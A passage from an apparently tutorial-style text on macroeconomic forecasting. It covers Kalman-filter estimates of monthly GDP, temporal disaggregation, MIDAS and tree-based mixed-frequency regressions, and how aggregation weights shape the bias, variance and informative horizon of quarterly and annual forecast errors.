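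The filter uses only past and current data. To reconstruct history, a second procedure, the smoother, runs backwards from the end of the sample and revises each month's estimate using later data. For example, a strong third quarter can raise the estimate for June.

### Results for the United States

The estimated φ is 0.56, with a standard error of 0.05, so a little over half of any deviation in the factor persists into the following month. The loadings are 0.48 for employment, 0.83 for income, 1.71 for sales and 2.10 for industrial production. When the factor raises monthly GDP growth by 1 point, industrial production grows about 2.1 points faster.

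Mariano and Murasawa build a monthly index by adding average GDP growth to the smoothed factor, taking a running total of the monthly rates and exponentiating it. Their index has a correlation of 0.984 with the Stock–Watson index, which uses the same four monthly indicators but not GDP. It matches seven of the twelve turning points in the National Bureau of Economic Research's recession dates and is one or two months early at the other five. They suggest that some of the official dates may be late, but concede that nobody can settle this without knowing how the bureau's committee chooses them.

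With a correlation that high, adding GDP can't have changed the index very much. But the units of the older index had no clear economic meaning, and adding GDP gives the index a scale, so that its movements now correspond to movements in monthly GDP growth.

The index differs from monthly GDP because it leaves out u, the part specific to GDP. The published coefficients imply that u is large, with a monthly variance of about 0.49 against about 0.12 for the factor, so the factor accounts for only about a fifth of the variance of monthly GDP growth. It accounts for about 70 percent of the variance of quarterly growth, because its movements persist and build up, while those in u tend to change sign after two months and largely cancel under the five weights. The draft calls the index "essentially" an estimate of monthly GDP, but the abstract of the 2003 version by Mariano and Murasawa is more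 careful and describes it only as "related to" monthly GDP.

The estimates of u are also the least reliable part of the model, because the only evidence about u is one GDP figure every three months. A forecaster can trust the quarterly growth rates from such a model more than its estimate for any single month.

### From the monthly state to a quarterly forecast

Once the filter has reached the latest month, T, forecasting is easy. Multiplying the state by F moves it forward one month, and multiplying by F three times moves it forward three. If the next quarter ends three months after T, the forecast of its growth is

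μ_q + h F³ ŝ(T|T)

where μ_q is average quarterly growth and h is the GDP row of H. The product hF³ is a fixed row of numbers, so a forecaster can calculate it once and then needs a single multiplication to get from the monthly state to the quarterly forecast.

To see what this row contains, take the end of a quarter, month 3, and ignore GDP's specific part. Suppose that the factor is 0.3 in month 2 and 0.5 in month 3. With φ at 0.56, the forecasts for months 4, 5 and 6 are 0.280, 0.157 and 0.088. The five weights give

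⅓(0.3) + ⅔(0.5) + 0.280 + ⅔(0.157) + ⅓(0.088) = 0.847

Average quarterly growth in the sample was 0.80 percent, and adding the 0.847 points gives a forecast of about 1.65 percent. The shortcut is the same calculation with two coefficients, ⅓ on month 2 and ⅔ + φ + ⅔φ² + ⅓φ³, or 1.494, on month 3. Just over half of the 0.847 points comes from growth in months 2 and 3, before the quarter begins.

If the forecaster is one month into the quarter, F² replaces F³ and the rest is unchanged. For annual growth, the state has to hold 23 monthly values, and the 23 weights replace the five.

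### Splitting published quarters into months

Statistical offices often have the narrower task of dividing quarterly GDP they have already published into monthly figures. They call this temporal disaggregation. Jung (2025), in *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP*, tests whether machine learning improves on the usual methods. The numbers below are from the April 2026 revision.

Jung's procedure first regresses quarterly GDP growth on quarterly values of monthly indicators. It then applies the fitted relationship to the indicators month by month, which gives a rough monthly signal. Finally, it adjusts the signal until it agrees with published GDP.

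The comparison covers four methods for the regression step. The benchmark is Chow–Lin, a linear regression from 1971 that many statistical offices use. Elastic Net is also linear, but adds a penalty that shrinks the coefficients and sets some of them to zero. XGBoost adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, and the fourth method is a neural network with at most two hidden layers. XGBoost and the neural network can capture nonlinear relationships, such as a disproportionate fall in GDP when industrial production falls during a crisis.

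Jung uses 10 to 15 indicators each for China, Germany, the UK and the United States, with data from the early 1990s to 2023 or 2024. Jung trains each method on the first half of the sample, predicts GDP growth in the next quarter from that quarter's indicators, then adds that quarter to the training data and repeats. The US results depend heavily on whether the regression also includes indicators from earlier quarters. The table gives the out-of-sample R-squared, which is negative when the predictions were worse than a constant.

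| Method | Current quarter's indicators | Plus one earlier quarter | Plus two earlier quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow–Lin | 0.72 | 0.27 | −1.07 |
| Elastic Net | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Neural network | 0.41 | −1.50 | −0.09 |

With 15 indicators and two earlier quarters, the regression has 45 coefficients, estimated at first from only 66 quarters. Chow–Lin then fits noise, while Elastic Net can use the extra information because its penalty discards most of it. Jung concludes that the gains come from the penalty, not from nonlinearity, and recommends Chow–Lin when there are few indicators and Elastic Net when there are many.

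That conclusion seems plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The US comparison uses only about 53 quarters, including the pandemic, and even the gap between 0.87 and 0.27 is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Almost no method worked in the other countries. The best R-squared was 0.31 in Germany, from the neural network, and below 0.10 in the UK and China.

An earlier quarter may also help for a simpler reason. Jung sums each indicator's growth over the three months of a quarter, which gives end-to-end growth. GDP growth is instead the change between quarterly averages, which puts a third of the weight on growth in the last two months of the previous quarter. Without an earlier quarter, the regression omits those months.

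The adjustment in the third step uses the five weights as a constraint. Let ỹ be the monthly signal, z the published quarterly growth rates, and M a matrix with one row of five weights for each quarter. The adjusted monthly growth rates are

ŷ = ỹ + Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹(z − Mỹ)

The last bracket is the amount by which the signal misses each quarter's growth. The formula spreads this miss over the months with the smallest possible sum of squared changes. For a single quarter with a miss of 0.19 points, the changes are 0.03, 0.06, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03, the same as in the Kalman example. The two match because the smallest adjustment is also the best one if the errors in the monthly signal are uncorrelated and equally large. Neighbouring quarters share two monthly growth rates, so the formula has to solve for all quarters at once.

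When the signal is weak, the quarterly constraint largely determines the monthly estimates. Jung's estimates for the UK have a correlation of 0.999 with official monthly GDP in levels, although the regression explains almost nothing. This correlation is weak evidence that the monthly estimates are accurate, because both series match the same quarterly GDP, including its trend and its collapse in 2020. Their levels would correlate strongly almost however the months were divided. Correlating monthly growth rates would be a much harder test. The US estimates have a correlation of 0.85 with an earlier monthly GDP series, but that figure is for growth over three-month periods rather than single months.

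### Weights estimated from data

The five weights in all of these methods are fixed by the accounting that relates GDP's monthly growth to its quarterly growth, so they don't depend on the data. A forecaster can also skip monthly GDP and regress quarterly GDP growth directly on the monthly values of an indicator, such as employment growth. The weights in that regression describe how useful each month of the indicator is for predicting GDP, and they have to be estimated from data.

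Armesto, Engemann and Owyang (2010), in *Forecasting with Mixed Frequencies*, describe three ways of choosing these weights. A simple average gives every month the same weight, which discards any information about timing. Estimating a separate coefficient for each observation preserves the timing, but the number of coefficients can get out of hand: predicting a monthly variable from four months of daily data takes about 80. Mixed data sampling, or MIDAS, is a compromise in which a smooth curve with one or two parameters determines all the weights. In a common version, the weight on the k-th latest of n observations is

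w(k) = exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²) / [sum of exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²) for j = 1 to n]

These weights sum to 1, and a separate coefficient scales their combined effect. If both parameters are zero, every month gets equal weight. If θ₂ is zero and θ₁ is the log of ½, each month gets half the weight of the month after it, so three months get 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, starting with the latest.

Armesto and colleagues compared simple averaging, MIDAS and separate coefficients on US data as first published. At the shortest horizon, MIDAS was more accurate than separate coefficients in every case and almost as accurate as simple averaging, except that it did slightly better than averaging at predicting quarterly GDP growth from monthly employment.

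MIDAS and the Kalman filter look very different, but Bai, Ghysels and Wright (2009), in *State Space Models and MIDAS Regressions*, show that they can give identical forecasts. In the simplest case there is one factor with persistence φ and one monthly indicator, which equals the factor plus noise. After a while the filter's gain settles at a constant, κ, and each month's estimate of the factor becomes

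f̂ₜ = φ(1 − κ)f̂ₜ₋₁ + κxₜ

Substituting the same equation for f̂ₜ₋₁, then for f̂ₜ₋₂ and so on, turns the estimate into a weighted sum of past values of the indicator. Each month has φ(1 − κ) times the weight of the month after it, or 0.4 times if φ is 0.8 and κ is 0.5. MIDAS weights decline at the same rate if θ₂ is zero and θ₁ is the log of φ(1 − κ), so given enough past months the regression reproduces the filter's forecast.

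If the filter also uses past values of the quarterly variable, its gain repeats every three months. A more elaborate MIDAS regression, with one set of weights within quarters and another across them, can still match the filter when φ is positive. Bai and colleagues derive these results for a quarterly variable that is a reading taken at the end of the quarter. With GDP's five weights in the measurement equation, the simple pattern of decline would no longer be exact.

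In more complicated models where MIDAS only approximately matches the Kalman filter, Bai and colleagues found the two methods' forecast errors practically equal. A state-space model has more room for error because it needs an equation for every series. The version that Mariano and Murasawa chose has 21 coefficients, excluding the means, while a MIDAS regression with one indicator may need only about five. When Bai and colleagues generated data with two factors but gave the filter a one-factor model, MIDAS usually had a lower error variance, typically by 10 to 20 percent. This test favours MIDAS somewhat, because they chose its weights with knowledge of the true model.

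On real data, neither MIDAS nor the filter was clearly better at predicting US GDP growth from 1979 to early 2009 with nine monthly indicators, used one at a time. MIDAS did better with consumer expectations and with the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The filter did better with personal income and manufacturing, and results for the other indicators were mixed.

MIDAS still requires the forecaster to choose a family of curves. *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* (Corillon, Smeekes and Wilms, 2026) introduces StarTime, a method that uses the data to determine whether to aggregate. StarTime arranges the observations of each indicator in a tree, with days grouped into weeks, weeks into months and months into a quarter. The coefficient on one month's value is the sum of a term for that month and a term for the whole quarter. A penalty pushes as many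 terms as possible to zero. If the three monthly terms are zero, the months share one coefficient and the regression in effect uses a quarterly total. If the terms for a month and the quarter are both zero, that month drops out of the regression.

They tested it on US GDP with data from 1992 to mid-2025. The table gives the RMSE, in percentage points of quarterly growth, for a version that uses 10 weekly and monthly indicators and estimates each regression on 105 quarters. The nowcasts in the upper two rows use indicators from the quarter itself, while the lower two rows use only earlier GDP growth.

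| Method | Whole test period | 2020 and 2021 | Other quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarTime nowcast | 1.41 | 2.46 | 0.41 |
| MIDAS nowcast with a penalty | 1.91 | 3.39 | 0.39 |
| Regression on the previous quarter's growth | 3.66 | 6.54 | 0.54 |
| Previous quarter's growth repeated | 3.95 | 7.07 | 0.59 |

StarTime's advantage over MIDAS comes entirely from the eight pandemic quarters. MIDAS is more accurate for forecasts of the next quarter, with an RMSE of 1.74 compared with 2.14 for StarTime. Corillon and colleagues found that no single model dominated in formal tests. They used revised data, so a forecaster working at the time would probably have done worse. Adding more indicators, including daily ones, raised StarTime's nowcast RMSE to 1.82.

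In nowcasts, StarTime always kept industrial production from the first month of the quarter, but kept the other two months in only 35 percent of the regressions. In forecasts of the next quarter, it always kept the latest month and kept the one before it 54 percent of the time. Corillon and colleagues attribute such patterns to the economic character of each indicator, but they may partly reflect the arithmetic of aggregation. The five weights are largest for the first month of the current quarter and, within the previous quarter, for the last month, so an indicator that simply grew in step with GDP would be most useful in the same months that StarTime kept most often.

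### Monthly GDP forecasts at a British institute

The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) in London doesn't need to estimate past monthly GDP because it has official figures. Its GDP tracker, described in *GDP Remains Flat in Q3; Recession Avoided This Year* (Bejarano Carbo, 2023), forecasts GDP for the coming months and uses those forecasts to calculate quarterly growth. Statistical models predict ten components of monthly GDP from their past movements and from business surveys. NIESR adds up the components to get GDP for each month, then compares each three-month period with the three months before. It publishes four estimates for a quarter before the first official figure.

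In October 2023, with official data up to August, NIESR expected no growth in September and a fall of 0.1 percent for the third quarter. GDP then grew 0.2 percent in September, and the quarter came out flat. As the last month of the quarter, September has a weight of ⅓, so the surprise added only about 0.07 percentage points to quarterly growth. A downward revision to August, from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, subtracted about the same amount. The improvement in the quarterly figure must therefore reflect rounding or changes to earlier months.

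Bejarano Carbo gives the tracker's average absolute error as 0.22 percentage points against the first official estimates, but the quarterly errors listed with it show that this average covers only the 13 quarters from late 2016 to the end of 2019. Including the four quarters of 2020 raises it to about 0.65. The largest of these errors is for the last quarter of 2020, when NIESR predicted a fall of 2.2 percent and the first official estimate was growth of 1.0 percent. The tracker's estimates for quarters before its launch in July 2018 are reconstructions, which NIESR made later from the data available at the time.

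Even 0.22 points is not small for an economy that was growing by about 0.3 percent a quarter. The tracker did better than repeating the previous quarter's first estimate, which would have given an average error of 0.30 points from 2017 to 2019. A constant forecast of 0.3 percent would have done slightly better than the tracker, with an error of 0.18 points over the 13 quarters, although nobody could have known the best constant in advance.

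### When a month is never published

Monthly series sometimes have gaps. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect consumer prices during the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025. It never published most October indexes, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. Publication resumed with the November indexes, so growth from September to November is available for most series, but growth in each of the two months is not.

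A Kalman filter can handle the missing October index without filling it in. It skips October, and in November its measurement equation sets the sum of the two monthly log growth rates equal to the published two-month growth. Other methods need a number for October. For its seasonal adjustment, the Bureau of Labor Statistics used the geometric mean of the September and November indexes, which gives both months the same log growth. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach* (2025) describes using the bank's forecasting model to estimate October's inflation, then calculating November's from the published November level. If the October estimate is 0.1 points too high, November's is 0.1 points too low. These errors cancel in end-to-end growth. Given the aggregation weights, they change fourth-quarter growth by about 0.03 points and annual-average growth by about 0.01.

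The bureau's annual average for 2025 covers the 11 published months. Since October comes after the middle of the year, leaving it out lowers the average when prices are rising. With steady inflation of 0.25 percent a month, the average is about 0.08 percent too low, which takes about 0.08 percentage points off annual-average inflation in 2025 and adds about the same amount in 2026. A forecaster predicting the official figure for 2025 should average the same 11 months.

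Rents are a harder problem because the November level was itself too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys each group of rented homes every six months. It had no October rents for the group last surveyed in April, so it left the rent index unchanged in October and then added one month's growth in November. The index missed about a month of rent increases until April 2026, when the bureau surveyed the same homes again. Dividing growth differently between October and November cannot restore the missing increase, which also made December-on-December inflation for 2025 too low.

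## How accurate the aggregated forecast is

An aggregated forecast is a weighted sum of monthly forecasts, so its error is the same weighted sum of the monthly errors. If eᵢ is the error in month i and wᵢ is that month's weight, then

aggregate error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Suppose for now that statistical agencies publish each month's data immediately and never revise them. Past months then contribute no error. A forecast of a quarter made at the end of the previous quarter has three monthly errors, with weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓. A forecast of a calendar year made on the last day of the previous year has twelve, with weights that fall from 1 in January to 1/12 in December.

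### Bias and optimality

The bias of the aggregate is the weighted sum of the monthly biases. If the forecasts are on average 0.1 percentage points too high in every month, the quarterly forecast is 0.2 points too high, because its three weights sum to 2, and the calendar-year forecast is 0.65 points too high. Biases of opposite sign may cancel, depending on the weights. If the forecasts are 0.1 points too low for the first month and 0.1 points too high for the third, the forecast of end-to-end growth has no bias, but the forecast of period-average growth is about 0.07 points too low, because the first month has three times the weight of the third.

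Professional forecasts of annual growth seem to have little bias. Krüger and Plett found that allowing for a constant bias in a model of German and US forecast errors made almost no difference to the results. Patton and Timmermann found no significant bias in forecasts of US GDP growth for 1991 to 2004, and only borderline evidence of bias in inflation forecasts made 19 months or more before the end of the year. These tests can't rule out monthly biases that cancel within the year.

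Optimality passes through too if the aim is to minimise the MSE. The best forecast is then the mean of the possible outcomes given what the forecaster knows, and the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means:

E(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃) = w₁E(g₁) + w₂E(g₂) + w₃E(g₃)

This is true however strongly the months depend on each other, but only if all the monthly forecasts use the same information. If a forecaster revises the forecast for the first month after new data arrive but leaves the other two unchanged, the aggregate is no longer optimal. Exact growth also needs the small correction for nonlinearity described in the section on weights.

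Medians do not add up in this way. Suppose that growth in each of the three months is independently 0.3 percent with probability ⅓ and zero otherwise. The median for each month is zero, and predicting zero gives the smallest average absolute error for that month. The weighted sum of the three medians is also zero. But the quarter's growth is zero only if growth is zero in all three months, which has a probability of 8/27, and the median for the quarter is 0.2 percent. A quarterly forecast of 0.2 percent has an average absolute error of about 0.15 points, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of zero. The monthly means are 0.1 percent each, and their weighted sum is 0.2 percent, which is the mean for the quarter.

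If the monthly errors are jointly normal, means and medians coincide and the problem does not arise. Otherwise, a forecaster who wants a small absolute error has to find the median of the aggregate itself, for example by simulating many paths.

### The variance of the aggregate error

The variance of the aggregate error depends on how the monthly errors move together as well as on how large they are. For three months, squaring the weighted sum and taking the average gives

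w₁²V₁₁ + w₂²V₂₂ + w₃²V₃₃ + 2(w₁w₂V₁₂ + w₁w₃V₁₃ + w₂w₃V₂₃)

where V₁₁ is the variance of the first month's error and V₁₂ is the covariance of the first two errors. For any number of months, the matrix form is w′Vw, where V holds the variances and covariances of all the monthly errors made at one origin. The MSE of the aggregate is w′Vw plus the squared bias.

The covariances between the monthly forecast errors are usually not zero, because all the forecasts are made at the same time and miss the same later events. If growth is persistent, an unexpected fall in month 1 also lowers growth in months 2 and 3, so the forecasts of someone who did not foresee the fall will be too high in all three months.

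A simple model makes this precise. Let monthly growth, measured from its average, follow

g(t) = r g(t−1) + s(t)

where s is an unpredictable shock with a variance of 1. A forecaster at the end of the previous quarter knows r and the latest growth rate, but not the coming shocks. The three errors are

e₁ = s₁

e₂ = s₂ + r s₁

e₃ = s₃ + r s₂ + r² s₁

The first shock appears in all three. With r = 0.5, the error variances are 1, 1.25 and 1.3125. The covariance is 0.5 between months 1 and 2, 0.25 between months 1 and 3, and 0.625 between months 2 and 3. Applying the weights 1, ⅔ and ⅓ gives the variance of the quarterly error:

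| r | Covariances ignored | Covariances included |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.70 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 | 2.81 |

With r = 0, the variance is 1 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 14/9. With r = 0.5, ignoring the covariances would give an RMSE of 1.30 instead of 1.68, which is 22 percent too low. With r = −0.5, ignoring the covariances would overstate the RMSE, because a month of unexpectedly low growth tends to be followed by a rebound, so the errors partly offset each other.

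Grouping the error by shock instead of by month shows where the uncertainty comes from. The quarterly error is

(1 + ⅔r + ⅓r²)s₁ + (⅔ + ⅓r)s₂ + ⅓s₃

With r = 0.5, the three shocks contribute 2.01, 0.69 and 0.11 to the error variance of 2.81. The first month's shock accounts for 71 percent of the variance and the last month's for 4 percent. Better information about the first month would improve the forecast far more than better information about the last, partly because growth in the first month has a weight of 1 and growth in the last has a weight of ⅓. For end-to-end growth, where every month has a weight of 1, the same monthly forecasts would give an error variance of 6.31.

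Because of the covariances, the forecaster who is most accurate in every month may not be the most accurate over the quarter, so a table of monthly RMSEs is not enough to rank forecasters on quarterly accuracy. Suppose that one forecaster's monthly errors have a variance of 1 and correlations of 0.5, while another's have a variance of 1.5 and no correlation. The first is more accurate in each month, but its quarterly error variance is 2.78, compared with 2.33 for the second.

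With a long enough record, a forecaster can aggregate the old forecasts and measure the errors directly, without estimating V. V is hard to estimate from a short record because twelve monthly forecasts have 12 variances and 66 covariances. The forecaster then usually has to derive V from a model of growth.

### How much of a year is settled before it begins

The same formula shows how much of the uncertainty about calendar-year growth has gone before the year starts. If monthly growth is independent from month to month, with equal variances, each month contributes to the variance of annual growth in proportion to its squared weight. Counting weights in twelfths, the eleven months of the earlier year with nonzero weights contribute

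1² + 2² + … + 11² = 506

and the twelve months of the later year contribute 12² + 11² + … + 1², or 650. The carry-over therefore settles 506/1156, or about 44 percent, of the variance before the year begins. The remaining 56 percent is the figure that Tödter's 2011 article *The carry-over effect and its value in forecasting annual growth rates* gives for monthly data.

With quarterly data, Tödter finds that 68 percent of the variance remains at the start of the year and 32 percent after the first quarter. The starting figure differs from the one for monthly data because Tödter assumes that quarterly growth rates are independent in the first case and that monthly ones are in the second. These assumptions can't both be true, since averaging months into quarters makes neighbouring quarterly growth rates correlated when the monthly ones are independent.

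With monthly data, the remaining share falls to 44 percent once January is known, 25 percent once March is known and 8 percent once June is known, so most of the uncertainty about the year's growth is resolved by midyear.

Positive autocorrelation raises the share of the variance that a forecaster can predict, because the old year's last months also contain information about the new year's first months. With r = 0.5 in the monthly model, the predictable share at the start of the year rises from 44 to 54 percent. Tödter writes that negative autocorrelation has the same effect, but according to the formula, r = −0.5 in quarterly growth lowers the predictable share at the start of the year from 32 percent under independence to 20 percent.

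Tödter also tested how useful the settled part is for forecasting German GDP before the financial crisis. One set of forecasts for growth over a four-quarter period used only average past growth. A second set used the three relevant quarterly growth rates that were already known, and average growth for the four quarters still to come. Including the known rates reduced the RMSE from 1.37 to 1.00 points, and the MSE by 47 percent. Replacing average growth with the latest quarter's growth raised the RMSE to 1.28.

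### How the error falls as the year passes

Patton and Timmermann model how the error in an annual forecast should shrink month by month. They split monthly growth into a persistent part x and a temporary part u:

gₜ = xₜ + uₜ

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The forecaster can predict x to some extent because a fraction φ of it carries over into the next month, but cannot predict u or the new shock ε. Their Proposition 1 gives the MSE for end-to-end growth over a year when the forecaster observes both parts exactly. Written as a sum, the formula for a horizon of h months, up to 12, is

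MSE(h) = hσ²ᵤ + σ²_ε × [sum of ((1 − φʲ)/(1 − φ))² for j = 1 to h]

where σ²ᵤ and σ²_ε are the variances of u and ε. The first term is the temporary part, which adds the same amount of uncertainty for every month still to come. In the second term, a shock that arrives with j months left, counting its own month, adds 1 + φ + … + φʲ⁻¹ to the year's growth. This sum equals (1 − φʲ)/(1 − φ), so early shocks do more damage than late ones.

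If h is above 12, the year has not begun, and shocks before its start also matter. A shock i months before January changes growth in the year by φⁱ(1 − φ¹²)/(1 − φ), which gives

MSE(h) = MSE(12) + σ²_ε((1 − φ¹²)/(1 − φ))² × [sum of φ²ⁱ for i = 1 to h − 12]

The extra terms shrink quickly unless φ is close to 1, so the error curve flattens at long horizons. When φ = 0, these terms are zero, and forecasts of end-to-end growth do not improve until the year begins.

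For official annual growth, Patton and Timmermann replace the twelve equal weights with their annual-average weights. The next table uses the smooth version of these weights and shows the percentage of the variance of annual growth that remains uncertain when φ is zero and when it is 0.66, one of their estimates for GDP. The second case has no temporary part, in line with the same estimate.

| Months to end of year | End-to-end, φ = 0 | End-to-end, φ = 0.66 | Annual average, φ = 0 | Annual average, φ = 0.66 |
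|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 87 |
| 12 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 38 |
| 9 | 75 | 62 | 25 | 14 |
| 6 | 50 | 33 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 25 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 |

At the start of the year, the definition of growth makes more difference than the persistence of the economy.

Patton and Timmermann compared the model with the average forecasts from Consensus Economics' monthly survey of private forecasters. For US GDP growth, the RMSE was about 1.5 points at 24 months, 1.0 at 12 months and 0.3 at one month. For inflation, it was 0.7, 0.5 and less than 0.06 at the same horizons. The MSE at 12 months was 44 percent of its 24-month value for GDP growth and 51 percent for inflation, roughly in line with the annual-average columns.

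The one-month-ahead forecasts of GDP growth still had a typical error of 0.3 points, although almost no uncertainty would remain if forecasters knew growth exactly up to the end of November. Patton and Timmermann attribute this to measurement error in past growth, which means forecasters must estimate past months as well as future ones. The estimates for past months then also have errors, so w and V have to cover all 24 months.

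Measurement error also makes the monthly errors more correlated. Patton and Timmermann (2008) point out in *The Resolution of Macroeconomic Uncertainty* that one reading that is too high raises the forecaster's estimates of past, current and future growth together. How much this harms the aggregate depends on the kind of error. If only one month's level is wrong, the growth errors in that month and the next mostly cancel, as with the missing October price index. An error in the growth rate itself shifts all later levels too, so it isn't offset in this way.

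The estimates fit this explanation, at least for GDP. The model without measurement error failed the statistical test for both GDP and inflation, but it passed for both once it included independent errors in measured growth. For GDP, the estimated variance of these errors was about a fifth of the variance of monthly growth, though the standard error was as large as the estimate itself. For inflation, where revisions are small, the model passed with only a little measurement error.

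The estimates of φ are less convincing, because they depend on the statistical method:

| Estimation method | GDP, error in growth | Inflation, error in growth | GDP, error in level | Inflation, error in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching MSEs, equal weight on each horizon | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Matching MSEs, statistically efficient weights | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.92 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

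Patton and Timmermann conclude that inflation is more persistent than GDP growth. The first two methods support this, but under maximum likelihood the difference is negligible. The shape of the error curve is better established than the persistence φ, because with only 14 target years, very different values of φ can produce similar curves. This is partly because the annual weights smooth growth whatever φ is.

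Krüger and Plett found a similar shape in forecasts of German GDP growth from 1991 to 2022. They used a weekly version of the model, with coefficients they chose to resemble the data. Its RMSE changes little beyond 80 weeks before the end of the year, falls steeply between about 70 and 20 weeks, and is almost flat in the last ten.

News matters most in the steep part of the curve. Isiklar and Lahiri (2006), in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, used the same survey for 18 developed countries from 1989 to 2004. They measured the value of each month's news by how much the MSE fell and by the average squared revision to the forecast. Both measures usually peaked 10 to 13 months before the end of the target year. In most countries the MSE fell by more than the revisions would imply, which suggests that forecasters reacted too cautiously to news.

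Isiklar and Lahiri attribute the peak to the time a shock takes to work through the economy. A shock in the first quarter can affect growth in all four quarters of the year, while a shock in the last quarter affects only one. They also suggest that the release of the previous year's GDP contributes. But they calculate the ideal pattern by treating annual growth as the average of the four quarterly rates within the year, which is close to end-to-end growth, whereas the survey's respondents forecast growth in annual averages. For annual averages, the weights on monthly growth peak in January, so news about that month would matter most even if growth were entirely unpredictable.

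Forecasts of US growth in 2002 changed most at about these horizons. The consensus fell from 2.7 percent in early September 2001 to 1.2 percent in October, after the attacks of 11 September, and to 0.8 percent in November. It then rose by 1.7 points between January and April 2002, and the outcome was just under 2.5 percent. September 2001 has a weight of 8/12, so output would have to fall by about 2.25 percent in that month alone to lower the annual figure by 1.5 points. Forecasters presumably lowered their forecasts for several months at once, and growth in those months then turned out higher than expected. The covariances in V measure this kind of correlated error.

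### How far ahead a forecast is informative

A forecast is informative if it has a smaller MSE than a constant forecast equal to the variable's long-run average. The MSE of that constant forecast is the variance of the variable itself. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, therefore measure a forecast's content as

content = 1 − MSE of the forecast / MSE of the long-run average

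A forecast has zero content when it is no more accurate than using the series' average as the forecast. Galbraith and Tkacz found that forecasts of 12-month inflation in the United States and Canada had more content than forecasts of monthly inflation at every horizon. Both sets of forecasts covered the same economies, but neighbouring 12-month rates have eleven months in common.

Overlap makes a year-on-year rate look predictable further ahead than a quarterly one. Year-on-year growth is approximately the sum of four quarterly growth rates. Suppose that these quarterly rates are independent and unpredictable, so forecasts of them have zero content at every horizon. If the forecaster knows growth up to the current quarter, next quarter's year-on-year rate contains three known quarters and one unknown. A forecast that uses the average for the unknown quarter then has a content of 75 percent.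 The content falls to 50 percent two quarters ahead, 25 percent three quarters ahead and zero four quarters ahead.

In the Bundesbank study *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) developed statistical tests for the longest horizon at which forecasts are informative. One test compares the mean squared error of the forecasts with the variance of the outcome, and the other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated. They applied both tests to Consensus Economics forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area from 1996 to 2016. For quarterly GDP growth, the median horizon across countries was 1.5 quarters by the first test and 2 by the second. For year-on-year inflation, it was 3 quarters by both.

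Breitung and Knüppel take the inflation result as a sign of "substantial difficulties" in forecasting inflation. They point out that forecasters who know the current quarter's prices should produce informative forecasts up to three quarters ahead through overlap alone, so the result does not show that inflation was easier to forecast. Japan was an exception when they included periods with large changes in value-added tax. Its inflation forecasts were informative at all the horizons they tested, up to six quarters, because governments usually announce such changes well in advance.

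The true horizons may be somewhat longer than these estimates. Breitung and Knüppel simulated growth that was slightly predictable at every horizon, but with 50 or 100 forecasts, both tests most often put the limit at one quarter. Their survey data cover at most 79 quarters, so the tests could easily have missed weak predictability further ahead.

Calendar-year growth has an even longer informative horizon. Isiklar and Lahiri found that forecasts had little value beyond about 18 months. The weights can reconcile this with the two-quarter horizon. At 18 months, the forecaster is in the middle of the year before the target year. If they can predict growth two quarters ahead, they can predict it up to December, and hence the carry-over into the target year, without knowing anything about the target year itself.

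The 18 months are only a rough average. The first forecasts, made 24 months ahead, beat a naive forecast that growth would be the same as in the previous year in only seven of the 18 countries. In Ireland, Portugal, Switzerland and the Netherlands, forecasters did not beat it until 10 to 13 months before the end of the year. Isiklar and Lahiri acknowledge that this comparison puts forecasters at a disadvantage at long horizons, because they did not yet know the previous year's growth.

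Percentage errors can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that monthly growth averages 0.2 percent, with independent variation around this average and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A forecaster with no skill predicts 0.2 percent every month:

| Period | Average end-to-end growth, percent | RMSE, points | RMSE as a percentage of average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.2 | 0.50 | 250 |
| Quarter | 0.6 | 0.87 | 144 |
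| Year | 2.4 | 1.73 | 72 |

The percentage error falls because average growth rises in proportion to the number of months, while the RMSE rises only with the square root of that number. The content is zero in all three rows. If the same forecaster predicts calendar-year average growth at the start of the year, the RMSE is 1.06 points, or 44 percent of average growth. The content is also 44 percent, all of it from the carry-over.

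A fairer test of skill compares the forecast with one that uses the known months and assumes average growth for the rest. Tödter made a related comparison for forecasts of German GDP by the Bundesbank and Consensus Economics from late 1999 to 2009. The next table shows the MSE at each stage as a percentage of its value at the longest horizon. The benchmark column shows how the MSE would fall if forecasters learned only from the carry-over. Tödter allows an extra quarter for publication delays and revisions.

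| Latest quarter treated as known | Carry-over only | Bundesbank | Consensus Economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, previous year | 98 | 115 | 119 |
| Third, previous year | 89 | 77 | 77 |
| Fourth, previous year | 68 | 69 | 68 |
| First, current year | 32 | 37 | 32 |
| Second, current year | 11 | 26 | 23 |
| Third, current year | 2 | 5 | 5 |

From the fourth quarter of the previous year onwards, the professional forecasts improved no faster than the carry-over alone would imply, and by the middle of the target year they had improved more slowly. Tödter takes a slow decline in errors as a sign that forecasters used the available data inefficiently. Data revisions could also explain it, since forecasters work with provisional figures. The sample is also short and includes the financial crisis, and the rise to 115 and 119 percent in the first row is probably due to chance. The table measures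 only how fast the errors fell, so it can't show whether the forecasts were more accurate than the benchmark.

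## How averaging over time creates dependence

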